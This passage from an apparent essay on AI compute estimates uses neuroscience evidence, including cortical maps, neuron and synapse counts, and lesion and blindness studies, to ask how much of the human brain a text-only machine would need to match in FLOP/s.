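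Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, go further and question whether thinking can be separated from sensing and moving. Across primates, supposedly non-visual areas of cortex expand along with the visual system. The primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, is about half as large in macaques as in people, but the visual areas beyond it are only 14% as large. Those later areas also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers. If Barton and Barrett are right, estimators can't isolate the compute used for thinking just by subtracting the sensory cortex.

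Comparisons among primates are also the main evidence against the idea that large brains chiefly serve large bodies. If they did, brain size should predict ability better after correcting for body size. In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues found that, among non-human primates, overall brain size predicted cognitive ability better than EQ, which makes that correction. Gorillas also outweigh people but have fewer cortical neurons, only about 9 billion. Body mass can explain 90% of the variation across animals as different as a small monkey and a gorilla and still leave a gap as large as the one between gorillas and people.

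Bigger animals don't seem to need more neurons in the deep structures either. Outside the cortex and cerebellum, an elephant has about 0.74 billion neurons and a person 0.69 billion. The minke whale has only about 0.09 billion, though a typical adult weighs nearly seven tonnes. Body size alone is therefore unlikely to set the number of neurons a brain needs, though a large share of the cortex could still be devoted to the senses and the body.

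### From species to machines

A correlation across species can't establish which regions a machine would need. The elephant shows that a huge cerebellum does not make up for having far fewer cortical neurons than a person, but not that a human-sized cortex would work as well without a cerebellum. Parrots are a closer test of whether a cerebellum is needed, but they still have large cerebellums for their size, and nobody claims that they reason at a human level. People born without a cerebellum are more direct evidence than any other species.

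The comparisons also count neurons, while in most estimates much of the compute goes to synapses. An elephant has about 1,430 grams of cortical grey matter, compared with about 630 in a person. If synapses were equally dense in both, the elephant's cortex would have about 3.4e14 synapses, while the human cortex has 1.5e14. At the same firing rate, a cortex-only count would give the elephant more than twice the synaptic compute of a person.

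Lower firing rates could reverse that result. If energy use per cortical neuron is as constant across species as Herculano-Houzel's 2011 work suggests, an elephant's cortex would use a third as much energy as a person's and would probably pass fewer spikes through its synapses. But Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite later findings that large neurons receive more energy than small ones, and the elephant's cortical neurons are very large. Without measured firing rates, it is unclear whether the number of cortical neurons is a good stand-in for the cortex's compute.

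Total neuron counts could also miss the abilities that matter for a particular machine. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* points out that a specific skill may need only a small network, which would barely affect brain size. Barton and Barrett add that tests of animal intelligence mostly look for abilities that people have, so they partly measure how much an animal resembles a person. This is a serious problem for ranking species, but it matters less for estimating the compute needed to match people, since human abilities are the target.

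## The cortex devoted to the senses and movement

A system that works only through text has no eyes, ears, skin or muscles, so the areas of cortex that serve them seem the easiest to leave out of a cortex-only count. These areas make up between a fifth and half of the cortex, depending on the published map. Maps can't show whether the areas also do work that a text-only system would need, and experiments on that question have had mixed results.

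### Mapping the sensory and motor areas

Neuroscientists draw boundaries between areas of the cortex where its structure, connections or responses change. *Organization of Visual Areas in Macaque and Human Cerebral Cortex* (Van Essen, 2003) projected the results of published brain-scanning studies onto a map of one person's right hemisphere. Areas dominated by vision covered about 27% of the surface, hearing 8%, touch 7% and movement 7%. The other 51% includes areas for thought, emotion and language. On Van Essen's map of a macaque's hemisphere, which used boundaries from his 1991 study with Daniel Felleman, visual areas covered 52%.

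Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016) published a newer map in *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*. They aligned scans of 210 young adults and drew borders where several measures, such as thickness and connections, changed sharply, dividing each hemisphere into 180 areas. Zhang, Rolls and Feng (2026), in *Sex differences in activations to the sight of faces, scenes, body parts*, list the volume of every area in a version of this map. The last column below shows sums of their figures.

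| Function | Macaque, share of area | Human, share of area | Human, share of volume (2016 map) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 52% | 27% | 14% |
| Primary visual area alone | 13% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Touch | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Movement | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| Hearing | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Total | 73% | 49% | 22% |

Most of the gap between the two human columns comes from where the borders lie. Van Essen's visual cortex includes a large part of the parietal lobe, towards the upper back of the brain, that becomes active when people shift their attention or move their eyes to a target. The newer map puts most of this part in a separate parietal group. It also separates the early hearing areas from a larger group that handles complex sounds, including speech, and the main motor area from the areas that prepare movements. Adding these hearing and movement areas, along with some smaller touch areas nearby,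 raises the total from 22% to 37%.

Other differences matter less. The cortex varies in thickness, so a region's share of the volume differs slightly from its share of the area. Van Essen's human map shows a single person, and the border of the primary visual area varies considerably between people. The volumes Zhang and colleagues list add up to about 930 cubic centimetres, but the brains Azevedo and colleagues studied had only about 630 grams of cortical grey matter, so the mapped regions probably include some white matter. This distorts the shares only if it inflates some regions more than others.

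The proportions in the macaque column are a poor guide to the human cortex. A macaque hemisphere has roughly 100 square centimetres of cortex and a human one about 950. On Van Essen's figures, the visual cortex is about five times as large in people as in macaques, while the cortex outside the sensory and motor areas is about 19 times as large. Much of what neuroscientists know about vision comes from macaques, but an estimator who used the macaque's proportions to exclude the sensory and motor areas would remove nearly three quarters of the human cortex.

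### How many neurons the visual cortex has

The primary visual area, or V1, has far more neurons than its size suggests. In 2016 Christine Collins and colleagues counted neurons across one hemisphere of a chimpanzee's cortex. V1 took up about 10% of the surface but had about 20% of the neurons. Its neurons were 1.2 times as densely packed as those in V2, the next visual area, 2.1 times as densely packed as those in the touch areas, and 3.3 times as densely packed as those in the main motor area. Neurons in dense areas tend to be smaller and to each combine fewer inputs.

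Part of the reason seems to be that V1 analyses each point of the image in many ways. Stevens (2001) compared primate species and found that the number of V1 neurons rises as the 3/2 power of the number in the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes. A species with four times as many relay neurons therefore has about eight times as many V1 neurons. One would expect a power of 3/2 if V1 added a third dimension, such as the angle of an edge, to a two-dimensional image. With N relay neurons, the image has a resolution of about √N along each side, and a third dimension with the same resolution takes N × √N neurons. People have 356 V1 neurons for every relay neuron, about four times the ratio in a tarsier, a small primate.

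The number of neurons in human V1 is uncertain. Carlsmith starts from a 1995 figure of about 3e8 for both hemispheres, but thinks it could be as much as ten times too low. One count in chimpanzees found 675 million neurons in V1, while the count by Collins and colleagues implies about 1.4 billion, and the human cortex has about twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. Carlsmith therefore uses a range of 3e8 to 3e9.

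Stevens's ratio of 356 V1 neurons per relay neuron gives a rough check. The 1995 figure works out at about 40 V1 neurons per relay neuron, which implies 3.5 million relay neurons on each side of the brain. If Stevens's ratio applied to that many relay neurons, V1 would contain about 2.5 billion neurons across both sides, close to the top of Carlsmith's range. A smaller relay count would lower this total.

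Scaling by area gives a lower number. In the chimpanzee, V1 has about 2.25 times as many neurons per unit of surface as the rest of the cortex. If the same is true of people, V1's 2.2% of the surface holds about 5% of the cortex's 16.3 billion neurons, or 800 million. Scaling by area seems better than doubling the chimpanzee's count, because V1 takes up a smaller share of larger cortexes.

Carlsmith found no good count of the neurons in the whole visual cortex and uses a ballpark of 1e9 to 1e10. The top figure would be more than half of all the neurons in the cortex. He thinks this looks too high, judging from pictures of the brain, although he notes that the visual areas are unusually dense. The maps also suggest it is too high. Van Essen's map, which has the larger visual cortex, gives 4.4 billion neurons if the visual areas have average density and 7.4 billion, or about 45% of the cortex's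 neurons, if they are all as dense as V1. Treating the 2016 map's 14% of volume as a share of area gives 2.3 to 4.5 billion. A range of 2 to 7 billion therefore fits the evidence better than Carlsmith's.

The difference between shares of neurons and shares of volume also matters for compute. Synapse density varies much less across the cortex than neuron density, so a V1 neuron has fewer synapses than a typical cortical neuron. Synaptic compute is therefore roughly proportional to a region's volume, while the compute for firing decisions is proportional to its number of neurons if every neuron needs the same amount.

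### Subtracting the areas from a cortex-only count

In a cortex-only estimate, 1.5e14 synapses that each receive 0.16 spikes per second, at 100 FLOPs per spike, require 2.4e15 FLOP/s. Firing decisions for 16.3 billion neurons, at 10,000 FLOP/s each, add 1.6e14, for a total of 2.6e15 FLOP/s.

The areas in the 22% set have about 22% of the synapses. They have about 26% of the neurons, using chimpanzee densities where they exist and the average elsewhere, because the dense visual areas outweigh the sparse motor area. Removing them leaves 1.9e15 for synapses and 1.2e14 for firing decisions, a total of 2.0e15. If each spike through a synapse took one FLOP instead of 100, removing these areas would reduce the total from 1.9e14 to 1.4e14. The reduction is about a quarter in both cases, so it hardly depends on whether synapses or firing decisions dominate the total, unlike the reduction from leaving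 out the cerebellum.

The table shows the results for other choices of areas. It applies each share to the whole 2.6e15, which is accurate to within a few per cent.

| Areas removed | Share of cortex | FLOP/s left | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary visual area | 3% | 2.5e15 | 1.03 |
| All visual areas, 2016 map | 14% | 2.2e15 | 1.2 |
| Vision, touch, main motor area, early hearing | 22% | 2.0e15 | 1.3 |
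| The same, plus areas that prepare movement and handle complex sounds | 37% | 1.6e15 | 1.6 |
| All sensory and motor cortex on Van Essen's map | 49% | 1.3e15 | 2.0 |

These figures assume that the sensory and motor areas fire at the average rate for the cortex. Leaving these areas out would save more compute if they fired faster than other areas, as they may while someone is looking around or moving, and less if they fired more slowly.

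Byrnes thinks human-level AI wouldn't need some of the brain's processing, such as smell, and guesses that leaving it out would cut the compute by roughly a factor of two. Smell accounts for much less than that. The piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell, is about 0.4% of the volume on the 2016 map, and smell takes up 1% of the macaque's cortex. Reaching a factor of two requires also removing vision, hearing, touch and movement, with their borders drawn as generously as Van Essen drew them. Byrnes was talking about the whole brain, so savings elsewhere could make up some of the difference, but within the cortex his guess is close to the most that anyone could justify.

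*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that human senses gather about 1e9 bits per second, while behaviour expresses only about 10. Much of this reduction happens in the eye, so the gap is weak evidence that almost all of the brain's compute serves the senses, or that a much larger saving is possible. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the retina receives 36 billion bits per second and sends on 20 million, so the cortex never handles most of the flow. The 2024 paper also distinguishes an "outer" brain, which handles fast sensory and motor signals, from an "inner" brain, which handles the few bits that control behaviour. It offers plausible explanations for the large number of neurons in the outer brain but finds none for the inner one. The lack of an explanation isn't a reason to think the inner brain could manage with less.

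A machine that does need to see can save resources in other ways. Byrnes points out that V1 consists of many small patches of cortex, each handling a tiny part of the view, and that each patch probably has to learn to detect edges for itself. A convolutional network, a common type of image-recognition program, learns one set of edge detectors and uses them across the whole picture. This greatly reduces the number of connection weights to store but saves much less compute, because the network still has to apply the detectors at every position.

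### Signals that have nothing to do with the eyes

Subtracting the visual cortex is simple only if it processes only visual information. Carlsmith describes several experiments that suggest it does more. Carsen Stringer and colleagues showed photographs to mice that were free to move and recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1). The same neurons responded to both the photographs and the animals' movements. Aman Saleem and colleagues had mice run along a virtual corridor with identical landmarks in two places. V1 responded differently to the same landmark depending on where the mouse thought it was.

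Human V1 also contains information that never came from the eyes. In 2016 Edmund Chong and colleagues showed people a striped pattern that seemed to rotate because it appeared first at one angle and then at another. The researchers could detect the intermediate angles in V1's activity, even though the screen never displayed them. In monkeys, Santiago Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 V1 neurons. The picture on the screen could account for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them, and in those neurons it accounted for about 28% on average. Some of the remaining variation is probably random noise, but some may come from attention, expectation or other influences within the brain.

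The mouse results may not carry over to people. In 2023 Bharath Talluri, Hendrikje Nienborg and colleagues looked for movement signals in the visual cortex of macaques. Once they accounted for how eye movements change the image, the animals' spontaneous movements explained very little of the activity. Activity in the visual cortex seems to be more separate from movement in primates than in mice, which use vision largely to guide their running.

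Even where the signals mix, the rest of the brain doesn't necessarily depend on them. When an animal moves its head, the whole image shifts on its retina, and V1 needs information about the movement to tell that shift from something moving in the world. If movement signals reach V1 for that purpose, a system without vision wouldn't need them. The position signals that Saleem and colleagues found are harder to explain this way, since knowing its place in a corridor helps an animal with more than seeing. Recordings can't settle whether the rest of the brain depends on these signals, because they show what information an area holds but not how other areas use it.

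### Visual cortex in blind people

A stronger objection to subtracting the visual cortex is that it can do work other than vision. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues scanned people reading Braille and found that V1 was active in those who had been blind since early in life. Touch tasks did not activate V1 in sighted people. The following year, Leonardo Cohen, Sadato and colleagues briefly disrupted the visual cortex with magnetic pulses to the back of the head. The pulses caused early-blind readers to make more mistakes in Braille but did not affect sighted people's sense of touch.

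In 2000 Roy Hamilton and colleagues reported even stronger evidence from one patient, a woman blind from birth who was an expert Braille reader. After strokes in the visual cortex on both sides of her brain, she could still feel the dots but could no longer read them. Her visual cortex had become necessary for reading Braille.

In people born blind, the visual cortex responds to language as well as touch. In 2011 Marina Bedny and colleagues found that parts of it respond more strongly to spoken sentences with meaning and grammar than to lists of words or nonsense. In the same year Lior Reich and colleagues found that a patch of visual cortex that sighted people use to recognise printed words responds to Braille in people born blind. Neurons there may be suited to working out the shapes of words, whichever sense supplies them.

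Blind people reason, write books and prove theorems, but these findings weaken the usual argument that the visual cortex is therefore unnecessary for such work. People born blind still have a visual cortex, and at least some of it is working on language. Their abilities show that the brain can do without signals from the eyes, but not that it could do without a seventh or a quarter of its cortex, which would have to be true to justify a lower compute estimate.

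However, the takeover doesn't show that language requires the extra cortex, since sighted people understand sentences well without using it. Blind people tend to remember words better than sighted people, and in 2003 Amir Amedi and colleagues found that blind people with more activity in V1 scored higher on a test of verbal memory. The extra cortex may therefore improve performance somewhat without being necessary for normal performance.

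### Mental images and the motor strip

Sighted people may also use visual areas to think. In 1999 Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues asked volunteers to picture a set of striped patterns with their eyes closed and compare them, for example by the length of the stripes. V1 became active, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses made the volunteers slower. If people also use mental pictures to work out how a machine fits together or how to arrange furniture, removing the visual cortex would remove one of their ways of solving such problems.

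A small percentage of people say they have never been able to form a mental picture, a condition called aphantasia. In 2020, Adam Zeman and colleagues reported from questionnaires that people with aphantasia often work in science and mathematics. Most respondents had volunteered, so the survey can't give reliable rates, but it does show that people can do demanding abstract work without reporting any mental images. Some of them may be using visual areas without being aware of it, and brain-scanning studies have not settled whether they do.

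The motor cortex is less purely motor than textbooks suggest. They show it as a strip across the top of the head that controls the body in order from toes to tongue. In 2023 Evan Gordon, Nico Dosenbach and colleagues scanned a small number of people for many hours each and found three zones in each hemisphere that interrupt this order, alternating with the foot, hand and mouth areas. The zones become active during many kinds of movement, not just those of one body part, and while people prepare to act. They also connect closely with a network involved in setting goals, noticing errors and controlling the body's internal state.

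This discovery matters little for compute. The zones help plan physical actions, and there is little evidence that they help anyone plan an essay or a proof. The main motor area is also only about 2% of the cortex's volume on the 2016 map, and the zones take up only part of it, so even counting all three would barely change the estimate.

### Reasoning without sight or movement

The better evidence for leaving out sensory and motor cortex comes from adults who have lost the tissue itself. When strokes destroy only V1, on both sides, the person becomes almost completely blind but can usually still talk, remember and reason. An adult's visual cortex has had little chance to take on other work, so the abilities that remain must depend mostly on other areas.

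People can also lose much of what the visual areas beyond V1 do without losing language. In the early 1990s Melvyn Goodale and David Milner studied a woman known as D.F., who had suffered carbon monoxide poisoning. She could no longer recognise objects or even simple shapes by sight, but she could converse normally and name things by touch. Her damage was only partial, so her case can't show that every part of these areas is dispensable.

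Paralysis does not always involve damage to the motor cortex, so a paralysed person's intact thinking may not show that the motor cortex is unnecessary for thought. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French journalist, dictated a book by blinking one eye after a stroke in 1995 left him almost entirely paralysed. But the stroke was in his brainstem, and it cut the route between his cortex and his muscles while leaving the motor cortex in place. Spinal injuries also leave it in place. Stephen Hawking is a closer test, because motor neurone disease kills neurons in the motor cortex as well as in the spinal cord, and he did original work in physics for decades after his diagnosis. He was unusual, though. Many people with the disease have some difficulty with thinking or language, probably because it often damages the frontal lobes too.

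Nobody has developed normally after losing every sense. Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind at 19 months, learned language through touch and went on to earn a university degree. She lacked the two senses that take up the most cortex, but she still needed a way to take in words. A text-only machine does too, but reading characters from a file takes far less compute than recognising them on a page or picking them out of speech. The areas that receive raw signals therefore seem the safest to leave out of the count.

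Those are also the smallest. V1, the main motor area and the early hearing areas together make up about 7% of the cortex, and adding the touch areas brings the total to 11%. The higher visual areas make up the rest of the 22% set. Cases like D.F.'s are reasonable but incomplete support for removing them.

The case for excluding more cortex than that weakens quickly. Much of the difference between the 2016 map's 14% for vision and Van Essen's 27% lies in parietal cortex, where damage can leave people unable to do arithmetic or judge spatial relationships. Some of the hearing areas in the 37% set respond to speech. A text-only system still has to calculate and understand sentences, so an estimator who excludes these areas would have to add back compute for those abilities. The defensible reduction is therefore closer to a factor of 1.3 than to Byrnes's factor of two.

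## The hippocampus, thalamus, basal ganglia and brainstem

Estimates based on the neocortex usually also include its "associated structures", because the cortex depends on deeper parts of the brain to stay awake, form new memories and pass signals between its own areas. Authors disagree about which parts to include, but the choice has little effect on the compute estimate, since the deep structures together hold about 1% of the brain's neurons. However, damage to some of them can harm thinking far more than losing the whole cerebellum does.

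### Which structures go with the neocortex

Definitions vary because some authors group brain regions by anatomy and others by function. The hippocampus is part of the cerebral cortex but not the neocortex, because it has fewer, simpler layers. The thalamus is not part of the cortex, but it exchanges signals with nearly every cortical area. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) therefore uses "cortex" to include the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex, and most of the thalamus. Its "brainstem" includes the hypothalamus.

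The basal ganglia are harder to place. Byrnes groups their large input region, the striatum, with the cortex, while Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* groups one of their output regions, the pallidum, with the hypothalamus and brainstem. In an older post, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, Byrnes grouped the neocortex with the hippocampus and parts of the thalamus and basal ganglia. He later added the amygdala and cerebellum to that group.

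It is reasonable to count the hippocampus, amygdala, thalamus and basal ganglia, which all work directly with the neocortex in learning, memory and choice. The main dispute is over whether to count the hypothalamus and brainstem.

### Neurons and synapses

The best single set of counts comes from an autism study, *Stereological study of the neuronal number and volume of 38 brain subdivisions* (2014). Wegiel, Flory and colleagues counted neurons in one hemisphere from each of 14 people with autism and 14 without. The table doubles their figures for the people without autism, assuming that both hemispheres have the same number of neurons.

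| Structure | Neurons | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Striatum | 243 million | 15.5 cm³ |
| Thalamus | 99 million | 10.9 cm³ |
| Hippocampus (Ammon's horn only) | 30 million | 2.2 cm³ |
| Amygdala (four main nuclei) | 22 million | 1.5 cm³ |
| Pallidum | 2.6 million | 2.0 cm³ |
| Substantia nigra | 1.4 million | 0.3 cm³ |
| Total | about 400 million | 32 cm³ |

The basal ganglia include the striatum, pallidum and substantia nigra. The striatum receives signals from almost the whole cortex. The pallidum and substantia nigra, which have only about 4 million neurons between them, pass on the striatum's output, largely through the thalamus and back to the cortex. This loop helps people choose between possible actions, and probably between lines of thought. Some neurons in the substantia nigra release dopamine, which strengthens or weakens connections in the striatum depending on whether an outcome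 was better or worse than expected.

Much of the thalamus carries signals between cortical areas rather than from the senses. Wegiel and colleagues counted neurons in only one of the hippocampus's two main parts. In 1990 Mark West and Hans Gundersen counted about 15 million neurons on each side in the other part, the dentate gyrus, which brings the hippocampal total to about 60 million. The amygdala, which attaches emotional value to what a person perceives, has about 15 million neurons, apparently on each side, or 30 million in all, according to *Stereological Analysis of Neuron, Glial and Endothelial Cell Numbers*.

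Good neuron counts for the whole hypothalamus and brainstem are scarce, but subtraction gives a rough figure. Azevedo and colleagues found 0.69 billion neurons outside the cerebral cortex and cerebellum. Subtracting about 0.35 billion for the basal ganglia and thalamus leaves about 0.34 billion for the hypothalamus, midbrain, pons and a few smaller structures. This figure is uncertain because it combines two methods and two sets of brains, and it leaves out the medulla. Errors here hardly affect the brain's total, which is uncertain by tens of billions of neurons, as *Eighty-six billion and counting* showed.

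Synapse counts for the deep structures are even poorer. In *A single-synapse resolution survey of PSD95-positive synapses in twenty human brain regions*, Curran, Qiu and colleagues (2020) stained a protein found in excitatory synapses and compared the density of the stained spots across regions in four people's brains. The spots were dense in the neocortex and hippocampus, moderately dense in the thalamus and the caudate nucleus (part of the striatum), and sparse in the brainstem.

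If the 32 cubic centimetres in the table had as many synapses per gram as the cortex, they would hold about 8e12 synapses, or 5% of the cortex's 1.5e14. These densities suggest that this is a rough ceiling and the true number is probably lower, because the thalamus and striatum seem to be less densely packed. However, the stain misses inhibitory synapses, which are common in the basal ganglia. The brainstem would add a little more.

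### Patient H.M.

The best-known patient with damage to the hippocampus is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. He had severe epilepsy, and in 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes to treat it. The tissue included much of the hippocampus, most of the amygdala and some nearby cortex.

Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He forgot people he had just met and conversations he had just had, and this continued until his death in 2008. Yet when the psychologist Brenda Milner tested him two years after the operation, his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before. He could talk normally, hold a number in mind by repeating it, and remember much of his early life. He could also learn physical skills, and over several days he became good at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each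 time he thought he was doing it for the first time.

His case shows that a person can reason and converse with very little hippocampus. It doesn't rule out that the hippocampus contributes to thinking, partly because later scans found that some of it remained on each side. In 2007 Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked five people with amnesia from hippocampal damage to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a beach. Four gave fragmented descriptions, which suggests that the hippocampus also helps people picture situations they have never been in.

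A person also doesn't need an intact hippocampus to learn facts. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged early in life, in one case at birth. They couldn't reliably remember what had happened that day, but they attended ordinary schools and learned to read, write and speak at close to normal levels. They too still had part of their hippocampus, about half the usual volume.

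An assistant with Molaison's abilities could answer questions well but could not keep track of a project from one day to the next. A machine that does a person's job would therefore need some way to store and retrieve new experiences. Copying the hippocampus would take few neurons, since it has less than 0.1% of the brain's total.

### Damage to the thalamus, basal ganglia and brainstem

Small strokes in the thalamus can have severe effects. Schmahmann's 2003 review found that the effects depend on which artery is blocked. Strokes towards the front can leave people apathetic, disoriented and unable to learn new things. If the damage is on the left, they may also struggle to find words, although they can often still repeat sentences. Strokes near the middle cause drowsiness or coma, often followed by confusion and memory loss. In some people a single artery supplies this part of the thalamus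 on both sides, so one clot can damage both and cause lasting dementia. Strokes towards the back and outer side mostly cause numbness and leave thinking largely intact.

A region's share of the brain's neurons is a poor guide to how much a person needs it. People born without a cerebellum lack about 69 billion neurons, yet some have held jobs. A stroke that destroys one cubic centimetre of thalamus kills only about 9 million, by Wegiel and colleagues' figures, but it can do serious harm because large areas of cortex depend on signals from the thalamus. In one extreme case, an American woman named Karen Ann Quinlan spent ten years in a vegetative state. Hannah Kinney and colleagues reported in 1994 that her thalamus was much more damaged than her cortex.

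Damage to the basal ganglia usually affects movement, as in Parkinson's disease, but it can also take away initiative. In 1994 Kailash Bhatia and David Marsden reviewed 240 published cases of damage to the region. The most common change in behaviour was abulia, a loss of initiative, which affected 13% of patients. Some people with abulia can still answer questions sensibly when prompted.

The amygdala seems less important for reasoning. A rare disease destroyed it on both sides of the brain in a woman known as S.M. She showed almost no fear of snakes, spiders or threatening people, but her intelligence was in the normal range.

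The brainstem has the most immediate effect on the rest of the brain. Merker describes how Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun found in the late 1940s that stimulating small groups of cells in an animal's pons and midbrain activated its whole cortex. Destroying those cells could put the animal into a coma. By contrast, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed large pieces of cortex from epilepsy patients who were awake under local anaesthetic, and he and Herbert Jasper reported that the patients stayed conscious and kept communicating. But a computer doesn't need a brainstem to keep it awake, so a machine may have no counterpart to this region, even though people cannot live without it.

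### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, a fetus loses most of its cerebral hemispheres, often because of a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem and cerebellum usually survive, so affected children show what the deeper structures can do with little help from the cortex.

Merker read more than 26,000 messages in an online group for the children's parents and carers, and spent a week with five of the families in 2004. The children were awake and often alert. They smiled, laughed and cried in response to events around them, recognised familiar voices, and preferred certain toys and tunes. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on a favourite toy, apparently because they had learned what these actions would do.

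These children have severe physical disabilities and generally never learn to speak. Nothing Merker describes requires language, abstract reasoning or a plan of more than a step or two. His evidence comes mostly from parents and his own observations rather than formal tests, although Alan Shewmon and colleagues had examined four such children in 1999 and judged all four conscious.

Most of the debate about Merker's work concerns his argument that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness without the cortex. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls this "a distinctly minority view", and *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* calls earlier arguments of this kind overreaching. One objection is that the children may rely on remnants of cortex. Merker replies that the surviving cortex is more often visual than auditory, yet the children usually hear better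 than they see.

The compute question doesn't depend on who is right. Even on Merker's view, higher forms of thought may require the cortex, according to Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw*. The children's abilities support the usual assumption that the brainstem alone can't produce language or reasoning, though their illnesses and physical disabilities make it hard to know exactly what they understand.

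### What a machine would need

Jeff Hawkins, a handheld-computer entrepreneur who founded a neuroscience institute, argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that intelligence lies in the neocortex. The neocortex makes up about 70% of the brain's volume, according to the South China Morning Post's *In A Thousand Brains, Jeff Hawkins presents his theory of intelligence*. Hawkins calls everything else the "old brain". A crocodile cares for its young and finds its way around without a proper neocortex, but it can't do mathematics or engineering. Hawkins concludes that engineers can build an intelligent machine by copying the principles of the neocortex, without working out how the old brain functions.

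Byrnes agrees that most of the brainstem's complexity is unnecessary, but he draws the line elsewhere. He divides the brain into two systems:

- The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Byrnes thinks it starts out producing useless signals and acquires nearly all its abilities through experience.
- The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits are largely built in by the genes, and it sends the learning subsystem rewards and other signals that determine what it learns to do.

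Grouping regions this way avoids a weakness in Hawkins's account. The hippocampus, thalamus and basal ganglia are probably part of human intelligence, as the evidence from H.M. and thalamic strokes suggests. Calling them "old" is also misleading, because the earliest vertebrates already had simple forms of both the cortex and the deeper structures.

Byrnes argues that a machine would need some equivalent of the steering subsystem, at least early in training. Without a drive such as curiosity, it might never explore enough to learn much. It might also need a built-in tendency to pay attention to people and language, because curiosity alone could lead it to study patterns in the clouds instead. It would not need hunger, a fear of spiders or human social instincts. Byrnes notes that people with very different social instincts, including S.M. and some psychopaths, still have general intelligence.

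Hawkins does not think a neocortex alone would do anything useful. He compares it to a map, which can show how to reach a place but does not provide a reason to go there. He expects designers to add goals, since robots sent to build a base on Mars would otherwise do nothing. Hawkins and Byrnes therefore largely agree that a machine needs something to direct it, but they disagree about how hard that part is to build. Hawkins treats it as an ordinary engineering task. Byrnes thinks a steering system good enough to produce intelligence might be fairly easy to build, but that nobody knows how to write one that would reliably keep the machine under human control.

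In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted more than three million cell nuclei from human brains by which genes were active, and found an especially wide variety of neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain. This variety is a measure of how much there is to design, but a region can have many kinds of neuron without needing much compute.

### The cost of including them

The cortex-only estimate in the previous section was 2.6e15 FLOP/s, assuming 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse and 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The 0.69 billion neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum add 6.9e12 FLOP/s for firing decisions. Another 8e12 synapses, at the cortical rate of 0.16 spikes per second, add 1.3e14 FLOP/s, so the total rises by about 5%. With one FLOP per spike instead of 100, it rises by about 4%. The two increases are similar because the deep structures have about 4% as many neurons as the cortex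 and at most about 5% as many synapses.

Firing rates are the main uncertainty. Some deep neurons fire much faster than cortical ones, and cells in the pallidum can fire dozens of times a second. If synapses in the deep structures received spikes ten times as often as those in the cortex, including them would raise the total by about half. Such a high rate seems unlikely because it would take a lot of energy, and scans show that the thalamus and striatum use about as much glucose per gram as cortical grey matter.

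An increase of 5% is tiny beside the other uncertainties, since Carlsmith's range for the whole brain spans a factor of 10,000. An estimator can include every deep structure without arguing that any is dispensable. Hawkins and Byrnes could accept the same FLOP/s figure, because their disagreement is about what to build.

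## How much of the cortex language and reasoning use

Leaving out the sensory and motor areas lowers a cortex-only estimate by about a quarter. Counting only the areas that a given kind of thinking uses can lower it further. Brain scans suggest that about 6% of the cortex specialises in language and 6% to 15% in solving hard problems. A few people with only half a working cortex have finished university. Two other findings are weaker evidence than they seem that thinking needs very little compute. People act on only about 10 bits of information per second, and hard mental work barely raises the brain's energy use.

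### The language and problem-solving networks

The language network is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left, that respond to sentences whether a person reads or hears them. Its exact position varies between people, so researchers now map it in each person separately. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* did this by finding areas whose activity rises and falls together while a person rests. In each of the last five people mapped, the network had prominent frontal and temporal areas on the left, closely bordered by neighbouring networks.

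In 2019 Jie Lisa Ji and colleagues also used activity at rest to sort the 360 areas of the 2016 cortical map into 12 networks. They assigned 23 areas, or 6%, to the language network.

The multiple-demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, becomes more active when almost any task gets harder. In *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020) located it using scans of 449 people. They compared remembering more items with remembering fewer, a hard reasoning puzzle with an easy one, and arithmetic with listening to stories. Ten areas in each hemisphere responded strongly in all three comparisons. Another 17 responded more weakly, according to *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network*.

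The table multiplies the cortex-only estimate of 2.6e15 FLOP/s by each network's share of the cortex. The shares are approximate because they come from counting areas, which differ in size.

| Network | Areas, out of 360 | Share of cortex | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 23 | 6% | 1.7e14 |
| Multiple-demand, core only | 20 | 6% | 1.4e14 |
| Multiple-demand, with weaker areas | 54 | 15% | 3.9e14 |

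These figures probably leave out some of the cortex that the tasks need. Researchers find the multiple-demand network by subtracting activity in an easy task from activity in a hard one, so an area that is equally active in both does not show up. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* reports that activity usually spreads beyond the core into neighbouring networks, in a pattern that varies with the task. *Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain* reports that the network also has parts in deep brain structures and the cerebellum.

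### Reasoning without language

The language and multiple-demand networks do different jobs, so an estimate should count both. In 2011 Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues found that most language areas responded little or not at all to arithmetic, memory tasks or music. In 2020 Fedorenko's group pooled 30 scanning experiments and found that the multiple-demand network responded little when people simply read or listened for meaning. Reading computer code mainly engaged the multiple-demand network, even though code looks like a language.

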